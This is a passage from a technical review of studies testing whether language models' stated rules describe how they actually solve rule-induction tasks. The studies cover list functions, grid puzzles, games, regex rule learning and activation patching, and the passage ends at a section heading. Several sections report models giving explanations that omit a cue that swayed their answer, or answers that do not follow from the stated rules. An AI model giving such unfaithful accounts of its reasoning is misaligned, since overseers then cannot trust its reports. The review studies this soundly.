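To see whether resemblance mattered, the researchers controlled how close the examples were to the new list. They defined the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position, so [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are 1 apart. These are GPT-4o's results for lists of five numbers, with five examples in each prompt.

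| Examples in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Within 1 of the new list in every position | 84% |
| Within 1 in some positions but not all | 69% |
| More than 1 away in every position | 49% |
| Random | 66% |

Nearby examples clearly helped GPT-4o, as they did the other models tested, but they can't account for most of its success with random examples. Two random digits are within 1 of each other 28 per cent of the time, so two random lists of five digits are that close in every position only 0.28⁵ of the time, or 0.17 per cent. With five random examples, fewer than one prompt in a hundred would include one that close to the test case, yet GPT-4o answered 66 per cent correctly. Examples that were close in only a few positions, or further away, may also have helped.

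Nearby examples would also help a model that was looking for a rule, because comparing two lists that differ in one number shows directly how that number affects the answer. So the improvement alone doesn't establish that the model was adjusting the answer from a nearby example.

Li and colleagues also tested more directly how far a correct answer extended. After a model had answered one list correctly, they tried it on five others, drawn from wider and wider regions around the first. When the examples were close to the original list, accuracy on other lists fell as the region grew. In one setting it was above 90 per cent within a distance of 1, and in another only about 50 per cent over the full range. A model with the intended rule should do equally well everywhere, so this is better evidence than the perturbation check that the models weren't just failing to put a known rule into words.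 It doesn't show whether they made a local adjustment or used a different rule, because examples that are close together also fit more rival rules.

Models may also switch between methods. The researchers took cases with only distant examples that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had answered correctly, and asked each model to state a rule and apply it. Both were right about 74 per cent of the time. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models rely more on rules when no close example is available. The figure covers only cases the models had already answered correctly, so it doesn't measure their success rate on distant examples in general.

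A rule should also carry over when the same problem appears in another form. The researchers tested this by giving the examples as lists and the new case as a word problem about trading goods, or the reverse. Models did best when the examples and the new case had the same form, and lists transferred better to computer code than to word problems. This suggests that what the models had learned was tied to the form of the examples, though they may also have made mistakes translating between forms.

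### Winning a game without stating its rule

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could both state a rule and act on it. In their *HERO'S JOURNEY* games, from June 2026, a player reads accounts of earlier adventures, then has to defeat a new guardian. In four of the games, the guardian's class and role determine which weapon to buy. In the other four, they determine an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon. Replacing the names with nonsense words made little difference, so familiar associations probably didn't help the models much.

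The first of the two measures is a score for the stated rule. In a prompt separate from the game, the model describes the rule behind the earlier adventures. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, gives the description 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is partly right and 2 if it is right. The researchers then rescale the average to a range of 0 to 1. Qwen's marks agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

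The second measure scores play. It multiplies the share of games won by the average efficiency of the wins, which is

(n/t − 1)/(n − 1)

Here t is the number of attempts the player needed and n is the number that would guarantee success by trying every option. With five options, a win on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.38, on the third 0.17 and on the fifth 0. (The paper's own example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

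A player who tries the options in random order scores above 0 on average, because the right one often comes up early. With n options, the expected score is (Hₙ − 1)/(n − 1), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The last column of the table uses this formula. The other columns give the play score followed by the rule score.

| Hidden rule | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash | People | Play in random order |
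|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets the weapon's size, role its colour | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Class sets the size, except for one role | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Class decides whether role sets size or colour | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Class and role add up to a number of rituals | 0.35 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.42 |

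In the third game, both models played about as well as someone working through the six possible weapons at random. They didn't need a rule to reach those scores, so it isn't surprising that they failed to state one. The same is true of several other combinations of model and game. For example, Llama 4 scored 0.42 on the game with the rituals, the same as random play would, and 0.00 for its description.

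Across models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54 overall, 0.72 for the games about weapons, and 0.36 for those about an extra step. The last of these could easily have arisen by chance. Some of the overall correlation must come from general ability, because stronger models tend to do better at both tasks. The correlation doesn't show that a model wins the particular games whose rules it can state.

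The higher figure for people, 0.85, suggests a closer link between knowing a rule and acting on it. But only seven people took part, each playing one version of each game, and Zheng and colleagues call this baseline indicative. People also described the rule after playing, so they could learn from their wins and losses, while the models had only the earlier adventures.

#### Varying how much the examples reveal

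An experiment with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B gives better evidence that models use the rules. The researchers varied the number of informative adventures from none to twice the number needed to identify the rule. In four of the eight games, including the first two in the table, play improved until there were enough adventures to identify the rule and then levelled off, as it should if a model relies on the rule.

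In the second game, GPT-5.4-mini played well but scored only 0.42 for its description. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model used a rule it couldn't reliably state. But the model could also get the right answers without using the rule. In the first game, it could copy the weapon's size from an earlier guardian of the same class and the colour from one with the same role. This would give the same choice as the rule for every new guardian, so the model's choices can't show which method it used.

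In the third game, by contrast, scores were highest when the examples revealed only part of the rule, and fell as they revealed more. The scores followed the expected success of a player who picks at random from the weapons in the examples. Such a player is right half the time if the examples show two weapons, one of them correct, and one time in six if they show six. Zheng and colleagues therefore attribute success in this game mainly to copying.

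Copying is a less convincing explanation for Gemini's play score of 0.60 in the second game, where its rule score was zero. Each version of that game had two new guardians, one that followed the normal rule and one with the exceptional role. A player who believed that class always determined the weapon would beat the first guardian at once and so score at least 0.5 overall. Gemini may have been using this simpler rule. If so, it could have described its play accurately and still received no marks. The published marking instructions, written for the games with an extra step, give a rule based on class alone as an example of an answer that scores zero.

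Some models instead described the rule better than they followed it. In the game where class determines the extra step and role determines its timing, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 for its description but only 0.03 for play. Part of the difficulty was carrying out a sequence of actions. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the weapon or step instead of acting, it scored 10 percentage points higher in the games about weapons and 27 points higher in the others.

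### Correct grids from unintended rules

A low score for a stated rule doesn't show whether the model had another workable rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, later revised), Beger, Yi and colleagues therefore read the rules and sorted them by hand.

The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 based on simple ideas such as "inside" or "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The models received each grid either as an image or as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. They had to give a rule and the finished grid in the same reply.

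A rule counted as intended if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to take the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the correct grid, but only because of which digits happened to stand for which colours.

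Here are the results for models that received digits and could also run computer code. People saw the puzzles as images.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

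The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids. About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's.

The human figure is uncertain because almost 19 per cent of people's rules were missing, unclear or otherwise unclassifiable. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the figure would rise to 26 per cent, nearly the same as o3's. If they resembled the rules the researchers could classify, it would be about 9 per cent. The second assumption seems more plausible, since a vague or missing answer doesn't imply an unintended or incorrect rule, but the data can't confirm it. The share of correct grids with a clearly intended rule was almost the same for people and o3.

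People's rules for incorrect grids are missing because the original experiment did not collect them. The comparison of 27 with 7 per cent concerns only correct grids, so the missing rules do not affect it. Without them, though, there is no way to know how often people found the intended idea but made a mistake in drawing, or how often an unintended rule led them to a wrong answer. For o3, 52 per cent of incorrect grids came with unintended rules and 9 per cent with intended ones.

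The difference in format also matters because people who see colours can't be misled by the order of the digits that stand for them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, which nobody has tested. They argue that high scores on the digit version don't establish that a model has grasped the intended ideas, and this would be true however well people did on it.

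#### Whether the stated rule produced the grid

The researchers also checked whether each grid followed from the rule given with it. For every model, it did in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined, and in 98 per cent for o3 with digits. They take this as evidence that the rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. But the models gave the rule and the grid in the same reply, so each could have influenced the other. The same concern applies to Loo and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 showed high agreement with rules it had just written. A correct grid also can't show whether the model used the intended rule or an unintended one that gives the same result.

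The incorrect grids are better evidence of which rule o3 was using. About 61 of its 117 wrong answers came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Because the grids agreed with the stated rules 98 per cent of the time, only about nine of the 480 can have contradicted them, so most of these 61 wrong grids must have followed from the unintended rule. We would expect such grids if o3 was using a different rule, and they would not usually result from applying the intended rule carelessly or being unable to describe it.

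Beger and colleagues tested one suspected source of such rules, the numerical values of the digits, on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with unordered symbols such as "!" and "?", which should not affect a solver that ignores the digits' values. On ARC-AGI-1, the older benchmark on which ConceptARC is modelled, accuracy fell from 77.2 to 63.2 per cent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 in another. On its successor, ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 22.5 to 16.8 per cent and from 23.5 to 13.5. The model depended on the usual format, but not necessarily because it used numerical rules. It may simply have had more practice with grids of digits during training, which is one reason to treat the test as preliminary, as the researchers do.

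A single stated rule also doesn't reliably predict what a model will do next time. The researchers gave the models 48 of the puzzles three times each, and the rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55 per cent of the puzzles. The overall percentages were stable, so they describe a model's general tendencies better than its method on any one puzzle. Some of the variation may come from how the rules were categorised, since pairs of human judges agreed on 85 per cent of them.

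#### Intended rules with incorrect grids

When the models saw images, stated rules were often better than answers.

| Model | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Many of the errors were in perception, such as getting the size of a grid wrong, putting an object slightly out of place or confusing one colour with another. Such errors affected 49 per cent of o3's answers and 77 per cent of Gemini's. Gemini found the intended idea about four times as often as it drew the right grid, which a test that counted only correct grids would not have shown. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2024), Qiu and colleagues found that models can also fail to apply a correct rule when they don't have to interpret an image.

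## Making the stated rule decide the labels

If someone can't tell whether a stated rule describes how a model labels examples, they can use the rule to produce the labels instead. How well this works depends on what else can still influence the labels.

Suppose again that the intended rule for the 27 objects is "if it is a circle, it is blue" and that a model states "it is not a circle". The new object is a small blue circle, which is True under the intended rule and False under the stated one.

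In the loosest design, the model writes its rule and then labels the object in the same reply, with the examples still in view. It may follow the rule and answer False, or it may notice a blue circle among the examples and answer True. A stricter design sends only the rule and the new object to a second call. The answer should then be False, but the model can still make a mistake or rely on what it already knows, as InstructGPT did when it wrote "lives" after an instruction to add an "s". In the strictest design, a program applies the rule and always answers False, which is wrong but can be predicted by anyone who has read the rule.

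Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found signs that answers in the loosest design often don't depend on the written rule. In one of their tests, MiniSCAN, a model learns from 14 examples to translate commands in invented words into sequences of colours. Six models that reasoned in writing before answering were right 16.65 per cent of the time. In separate runs, the researchers tested whether the models could state the right rules and whether they could apply them when given them. The models could do both in only 5.32 per cent of cases, so about two-thirds of the correct answers seem to have been reached in some other way. A partly correct rule could account for some of these, but the researchers think the models also drew on the examples directly, as they do when they answer without reasoning.

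### Proposing, selecting and refining rules

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, compared the two stricter designs using the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They also let the model try to improve its rule before any results depended on it.

GPT-4 first proposes up to five rules. An interpreter, a program that can carry out a rule, applies each one to the examples, and the procedure keeps the rule that fits best. If that rule gets some examples wrong, GPT-4 receives those examples again with the expected and actual outputs and proposes new rules. The loop ends when a rule fits every example, or after three rounds. The interpreter then applies the best rule to new inputs. It has no access to the examples, so information from them can affect its outputs only through the rule.

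| Benchmark | What the model has to work out | Tasks | Examples per task | New inputs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | Which objects switch on a light | 100 | 6 | 4 |
| MiniSCAN | How invented words translate into colours | 100 | 14 | 10 |
| List Functions | How one list of numbers becomes another | 250 | 8 | 8 |
| MiniARC | How one 5 × 5 grid becomes another | 130 | 3 | 3 |

For ACRE and MiniSCAN, GPT-4 had to write its rules in a fixed notation. For the other two, it wrote them in English and then translated them into Python in a separate call. In the results below, the first figure is execution accuracy, the percentage of new inputs with the correct output. The second is the percentage of tasks in which every new input had the correct output.

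| Benchmark | GPT-4 answers from the examples | GPT-4 applies its own rule | Interpreter applies the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 / 28.0 | 77.8 / 47.0 | 82.5 / 59.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 / 0.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 / 39.6 | 65.8 / 50.0 | 71.2 / 61.2 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 / 13.8 | 10.8 / 5.4 | 18.7 / 14.6 |

When an interpreter applied the rules, they beat direct answers on everything except individual MiniARC grids. Much of the gain came from the loop. A single proposed rule solved 46 per cent of the MiniSCAN tasks, compared with 85 per cent after the full procedure. The loop also depended on the interpreter's feedback. When GPT-4 checked its own work instead, it got only 46.3 per cent of the MiniSCAN inputs right.

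GPT-4 applied the same rules less accurately than the interpreter on all four benchmarks. Asking it to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several answers, made little difference on MiniSCAN. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model could propose good rules without understanding them, citing the fall from 85 to 0 on MiniSCAN.

The fall from 85 per cent to zero exaggerates the problem, because a MiniSCAN task counts as solved only if all ten outputs are right. If GPT-4 had a 67.6 per cent chance of getting each output right, independently of the rest, it would solve 0.676^10 of the tasks, or 2 per cent, so a score of zero is about what frequent, independent errors would produce. The same calculation for the interpreter predicts 50 per cent, well below the actual 85, because its errors are concentrated in the tasks where the rule is wrong. The fall in correct outputs from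 93.3 to 67.6 per cent is a fairer measure of how badly GPT-4 applied its rules, and it still did slightly better with them than when it answered from the examples.

Newer models seem to follow their own rules more reliably, at least in arithmetic. When O'Brien and colleagues had another model turn explanations by GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 72B into programs, the programs' answers matched the models' own 92 to 99 per cent of the time. But that test used the least strict design, in which the explanation and the answer are part of the same reply. Models can also fail to apply a simple rule to long inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, had to decide whether every number in a sequence was positive. The prompt told it to scan from left to right and switch its answer to false at the first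 counterexample. This instruction improved accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer.

### Hourglass Reasoning

*Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, July 2026) introduced Hourglass Reasoning, a stricter way of organising the loop. It divides the work among separate calls that share no conversation.

1. In the induction stage, the model writes a schema for reading the inputs, such as how to pick out the shapes in a grid, along with notes on the individual examples.
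2. In the deduction stage, it uses these to write a rule for turning inputs into outputs. The system then discards the notes.
3. In the implementation stage, it turns the schema and the rule into a program.
4. In the refinement stage, it sees where the program's outputs differ from the correct ones, revises the schema and the rule, and writes a new program. This can happen up to five times.

Only the schema, the rule and the current program pass from one stage to the next. But every stage also receives the original examples, so they can influence the program without going through the rule.

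Zhu compared this with ordinary self-refinement, in which the model revises its solution in a single context containing the examples, the current version and the errors. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved on the first attempt.

| Puzzles | Model | Direct answer | Self-refinement | Hourglass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids (ARC-AGI-2) | GPT-5.5 | – | 51.9 | 60.6 |
| Grids (ARC-AGI-2) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 54.4 | 62.4 |
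| Unfamiliar languages | GPT-5.5 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| Unfamiliar languages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6 | 32.6 | 63.1 |

The language puzzles come from the International Linguistics Olympiad, and their rules had to stay in words. A separate model call applied each rule, with some of the examples in the prompt. Self-refinement did far worse on these puzzles than answering directly. Zhu attributes this partly to "lossy compression", meaning that putting an insight into a sentence discards subtle details that matter, and every revision discards more. The other suggested cause is that the model has to divide its attention among the rule, its application and the error messages in one context.

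The language results are weaker evidence of such a loss than they appear, because the methods were scored differently. For the two rule-based methods, the researcher withheld some of the examples as a check, and a run counted as a failure if the model got any of them wrong, even if it answered the test question correctly. Direct answers did not have to pass this check, which may explain part of the fall. The two rule-based methods can be compared fairly with each other, and Hourglass did much better than the other method although it also puts the insight into words. With up to five attempts, Gemini solved more puzzles with Hourglass than by answering directly (79.9 against 68.1 per cent), but GPT-5.5 did not.

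Further tests on the grids suggest that separating the stages matters more than the written rule. When the models wrote the same schema and rule within a single context, GPT-5.5 solved 41.5 per cent and Gemini 31.6 per cent, less than with plain self-refinement. But when Zhu removed the schema and rule from the refinement stage, so that the model repaired the program directly, GPT-5.5 still solved 58.1 per cent. A repaired program can therefore work well even when it no longer matches the written rule it came from.

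*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an older system in which a model proposed 64 rules for each problem about lists, condensed them to eight, and wrote programs that it revised against the examples. In 19.9 per cent of trials, none of the stated rules was correct, yet the program gave the right output for the test list. Some of these successes may have been luck, since each trial had only one test list, and a language model judged whether the rules were correct. Even so, an auditor of such a system should read the program, because the stated rule may not describe what it does.

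### RuleChef

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, released July 2026) uses a language model to write rules from labelled examples. Afterwards only the rules run, so the stated rules are the program. In the published tests, they are regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. One finds case numbers in court documents by looking for "no." followed by digits, a slash and more digits.

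RuleChef sets some of the labelled examples aside. The language model writes a first set of rules, receives a sample of their failures on the remaining examples and proposes patches. RuleChef keeps a patch only if overall results on the examples set aside do not get worse, or if the rules make fewer false matches there.

The main test was to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. A set of 22 rules found 71.9 per cent of the passages that human annotators had marked in 127 full decisions. A neural network trained for the task found 91.9 per cent and was also more precise, but a person can see why the rules fail and correct them. For example, the rule for quantities was wrongly matching case numbers such as 1432/03. One sentence of feedback raised its F1 score, which combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of correct passages found,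 from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. The same round of repairs lowered the score for demographic details from 40.4 to 37.7, although nobody had commented on those rules.

RuleChef can also learn from another model's outputs, without human labels. Kovács and colleagues tried this with customers' questions to a bank, which a language model was sorting by topic. From 50 of the model's answers, RuleChef wrote 40 rules, which covered 49.5 per cent of the test questions with a precision of 96 per cent. A company could use such rules for the questions they cover and send the rest to the model.

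### What the rules cost

Models are usually less accurate when they have to state a rule as well as apply it. GPT-4 labelled the 27 objects less accurately when it had to state a rule first. Across 16 models and nine benchmarks, Zheng, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning in words before answering lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points. Accuracy also tended to fall when the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, so the content of the reasoning was not the only cause. The added text apparently lowered accuracy by separating the answer from the examples.

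In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured what is lost by making the stated rule decide the labels. They used seven tasks in biology and chemistry, such as working out an invented genetic code. They also tried a version of Qiu and colleagues' refinement loop.

| Model | Direct answer | States a rule, then applies it | Refines the rule first |
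|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.5 | 26.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 38.7 | 39.1 |

Refinement made up the loss for two of the models but not for Gemini, the strongest. The averages combine different kinds of score, and some tasks had only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

This pattern has exceptions. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that ERIM-3B, a small model that works out a rule before answering questions about images, succeeded in cases where other reasoning models failed. Models in that study that stated better rules also answered more accurately, though general ability could explain both.

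The loss is greatest where the pattern is hard to put into words. On MiniARC, GPT-4 got 33.1 per cent of the grids right when it answered directly but only 18.7 per cent when its stated rules decided the answer. People described one of these puzzles as an object dropping and any full row disappearing, as in Tetris, while GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions for replacing one number with another. The MIRAGE tests had suggested that models often get a new case right without being able to state the rule, and a system that runs only on stated rules loses those answers. RuleChef showed the same weakness in one test, scoring 83.5 on dates, quantities and case numbers, which have a regular form, but 44.4 on names, places and other categories defined by meaning. A rule can also be wrong because the examples fit more than one rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) points out that existing tests don't explicitly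 check for this, and MiniARC tasks have only three examples.

Models may also state rules full of exceptions. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to patch a failing rule instead of looking for a new one. In one case, its first rule was to remove the number 2 from a list. After seeing an error, it changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained one, and otherwise remove 2. Such a patch improves the fit to the examples but may not help with the next list. Beger and colleagues found an extreme form of this in o3, which sometimes gave a separate case for each example instead of a general rule.

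RuleChef's check on unseen examples is one defence. Without it, refinement lowered the score on dates, quantities and case numbers from 74.2 to 63.2, and with it the score rose to 83.5. Another defence is to penalise long rules. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, do this in a model of how people learn concepts. Each candidate rule h consists of an English sentence and a Python program, and its probability after T examples is

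p(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ p(h) × p(e₁ | h) × … × p(e_T | h)

The first factor, p(h), is larger for shorter sentences. The others are larger when the program's output matches the examples. A rule with a separate clause for every example fits perfectly, but its length lowers p(h).

Making the stated rule decide the labels can also take a lot of computation. Hourglass used about three times as many tokens (units of text) as self-refinement with GPT-5.5, and the system that Parab and colleagues tested could need 257 model calls for one problem. RuleChef needed fewer than 20 calls to learn its rules for the court decisions, and none to run them.

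### Describing a process and replacing it

If a program applies the rule "it is not a circle" to every object, the rule has perfect behavioural faithfulness to the new system. It also has process faithfulness, because it describes how the system produces its labels. Both hold even though the rule is wrong about blue circles, and the only check needed is that the program applies the rule correctly.

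The guarantee covers only the parts of the rule that are written as a program. A rule such as "label the text True if it has a comic voice" still needs a model to judge what is comic, and that judgement is as opaque as before. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had this problem with a shopping assistant that had to decide whether a product suited a customer's answers. They could not generally write that decision as a program, so they asked a language model.

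The rule accurately describes how the new system labels inputs, but it may not describe how the model that wrote it answers on its own. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on MiniSCAN, GPT-4 got 61.7 per cent of the new inputs right when it answered from the examples, while the interpreter got 93.3 per cent right using GPT-4's rules. The two must therefore have given different outputs for at least 31.6 per cent of the inputs. On MiniARC, where the rules did worse than direct answers, the two sets of outputs must have differed for at least 14.4 per cent. So the rules did not fully describe how GPT-4 produced its direct answers.

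*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses programs to describe answers that solvers have already given, rather than to decide the answers. For one grid puzzle, the most common wrong answer matches a program that selects the rightmost object instead of the least common one. That program fits the first two examples but not the third. It is a hypothesis about how the solvers went wrong, and their answers to other puzzles could be evidence against it. RuleChef's rules are not hypotheses about how a model reasons, even when RuleChef learns them by observing another model. They reproduce many of that model's labels, but the model may have sorted the bank's questions without using any of the patterns in the rules.

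If a model has already labelled ten thousand documents, having a program apply the stated rule from now on will make future labels predictable, but it won't explain the existing ones. Comparing the rule's labels with the model's on those same documents would show whether the rule even predicts them.

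## Whether the label and the stated rule come from the same internal state

Loo and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels closely matched its stated rules, and inferred that both came from the same representation. To test this, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether the label and the stated rule change together.

The label and the stated rule can come from the same internal state even when they are produced in separate runs. Most language models process text from left to right, so their activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point. Two prompts that open with the same examples therefore produce the same activations throughout that opening, whether they end with a new object or with a request for the rule. If the model works out a rule while processing the examples, both runs can use it.

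### Four accounts and their predictions

Suppose a model sees some labelled objects, labels a new one correctly and states the rule "it is not a circle". This could happen in at least four ways.

- **Shared rule:** the model forms one internal rule from the examples and uses it both to label and to write the statement.
- **Separate rules:** the model labels in one way, and works out a rule from the examples separately when asked. It may have no general rule for labelling at all if it answers from nearby examples.
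- **After the fact:** the model labels the object, then writes a rule that fits the label.
- **Statement first:** the model writes a rule, and the written words shape the label.

| Account | Change the internal rule, then ask for the label and the statement in separate runs | Swap the label just before the model states its rule | Swap the written rule just before the model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
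| Shared rule | Both change | Statement stays | Label stays |
| Separate rules | Only one changes | Statement stays | Label stays |
| After the fact | Only the label changes | Statement changes | – |
| Statement first | – | – | Label changes |

The dashes mark cases that an account doesn't cover. A real model may also combine the accounts, for example by forming a shared rule but adjusting its statement to fit a label it can see. Since two rules often give an object the same label, changing the rule changes the label only on a diagnostic input.

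Even when the label and the stated rule come from the same internal state, the model may put that state into words inaccurately. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar gap between what models represent and what they report when they judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Later stages of training changed how the models read out what they represented.

### Activation patching, step by step

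A language model passes each token of the prompt through a series of layers, and every layer produces its own activations for that token. A researcher can therefore patch one layer and one position at a time. On a labelling task it could work like this:

1. Write a prompt with 15 objects labelled by the rule "it is not a circle", followed by a small green triangle. The model answers True.
2. Write a second prompt with the same objects labelled by the rule "it is blue". The model now answers False. Save its activations.
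3. Run the first prompt again, but at one layer and one position replace the activations with those saved from the second. Let the model compute the rest as usual.
4. Check whether the answer has changed from True to False.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions, to map where a patch changes the label.
6. Apply the patches that worked while the model states its rule, and check whether "it is not a circle" becomes "it is blue".

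Patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, can provide much of the benefit of extra examples when the prompt lacks them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a model on patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. The model got 17 per cent right after one example and 99 per cent after ten. The researchers then copied activations from the ten-example run into the one-example run at selected attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Accuracy rose to 88 per cent. When they copied only from the heads that retrieve the answer, it rose to 67 per cent, which suggests that the full patch transferred part of the rule as well as the answer.

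A patch can also flip a label without changing the model's internal rule. It might disrupt how the model applies the rule to one object, or insert the answer "False" directly. The stated rule should then stay the same, even if the label and the stated rule both come from that internal rule.

### A first test with labelled objects

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student thesis from Brown University, applied patching to the task with 27 objects. The thesis lists the model as "Llama 3.1 7b", presumably the 8-billion-parameter version, since Meta released no 7-billion one in that family. The model gave a label before a rule, which excludes the statement-first account.

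The researcher recorded one run in which the model labelled an object correctly, and another in which disturbing the label tokens had reversed its answer. Patching activations between the two runs showed which ones controlled the label. For the rule "not a circle", they were in early layers, at the position of the new object. For "blue or a circle", they were more spread out. In both cases, the stated rule stayed the same when the label changed. The thesis concludes that the label and the stated rule do not come from a single representation.

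Two further tests changed the text instead of the activations. The first used five rules, with ten sets of 15 labelled examples for each. The researcher replaced the new object with another that should receive the same label, and the stated rule changed meaningfully about 80 per cent of the time. In the second, the researcher flipped the model's True or False label for the object before it stated the rule, and the stated rule changed about 90 per cent of the time. The thesis therefore favours a version of the after-the-fact account in which the new object influences the label and the label then influences the stated rule.

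These results are hard to reconcile. If a swapped label changes the stated rule nine times in ten, then a label flipped by patching should usually change it too, because in both cases the model writes its rule after the flipped label. If each of the two patched prompts had an independent 90 per cent chance of a changed rule, both rules would stay the same only 1 per cent of the time. The patched prompts may have been unusual, or the two procedures may have differed in a way the thesis does not describe.

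The thesis calls its results preliminary, and the patching covers one run for each of two rules. The choice of model also limits how far the results apply to other models. In the thesis's comparison, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B did better than GPT-4 at labelling and stating rules together, while small models labelled well but did poorly when they also had to state the rule. The small Llama may therefore not have been able to keep a stable rule. The thesis also doesn't report how often the model's stated rule changed after an irrelevant edit, such as reordering the examples, so there is no baseline for the 80 per cent figure.

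The stated rule might also stay unchanged because the patch covered too few positions. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that, in tasks with several answers in a row, copying activations from a single position restored the first answer but not the later ones. A stated rule is a sentence, so changing it may require patches at more positions than changing a one-word label.

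### What rereading would predict

A model that rereads the prompt when asked for a rule would produce much of this pattern. Suppose the 15 examples fit "not a circle" and the model labels a small green triangle True. After the swap, the prompt contains a small green triangle labelled False, which contradicts "not a circle". Anyone who treated that label as a sixteenth example would look for another rule, perhaps "blue or a rectangle". The 90 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the written label influences the stated rule, but not that the model is justifying its own choice.

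Rereading the examples would also explain the patching result, at least if the model gave little weight to its own flipped label, because patching doesn't change the examples' text. It explains the 80 per cent less well, because a new object without a label adds no evidence about the rule, so a model that reread the examples carefully would state the same rule. But the model had labelled each object itself before stating the rule, and a wrong label on either object would have given it misleading evidence.

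One way to tell self-justification from rereading is to vary who supposedly gave the swapped label. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tended to stick to an earlier answer when they could see it, but not when they were told that another model had given it. If a swapped label changed the stated rule equally often whatever its supposed source, rereading would be enough to explain the change. The wording needs care because a message about an earlier answer can also pressure the model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) handles this by comparing three conditions: calmly telling a model that it preferred the response it had rejected, stating its preference correctly but pressing it to reconsider, and stating its preference correctly without pressure.

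### Stricter controls

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used a cue instead of a rule to test whether a model's explanation reuses the computation behind its answer. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked in a separate turn why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the cue in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent.

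The explanation may have omitted the cue because it had no connection with it, or the cue may have influenced the explanation without being named. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for a direction in the activations (a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers) that indicated which option the cue had named. In the most promising case, such a direction tracked the cue almost perfectly, and changing it affected the explanation more than changing a random direction did. But a direction found by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which cue the model had seen.

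One test on the fourth model did pass its control, though the edits it compared were unequal in size. Eftekharizadeh leaves open whether explanations draw on the cue and argues that a failed test supports only the conclusion "not established". By that standard, the Brown thesis neither establishes nor rules out a shared rule.

### Task vectors and function vectors

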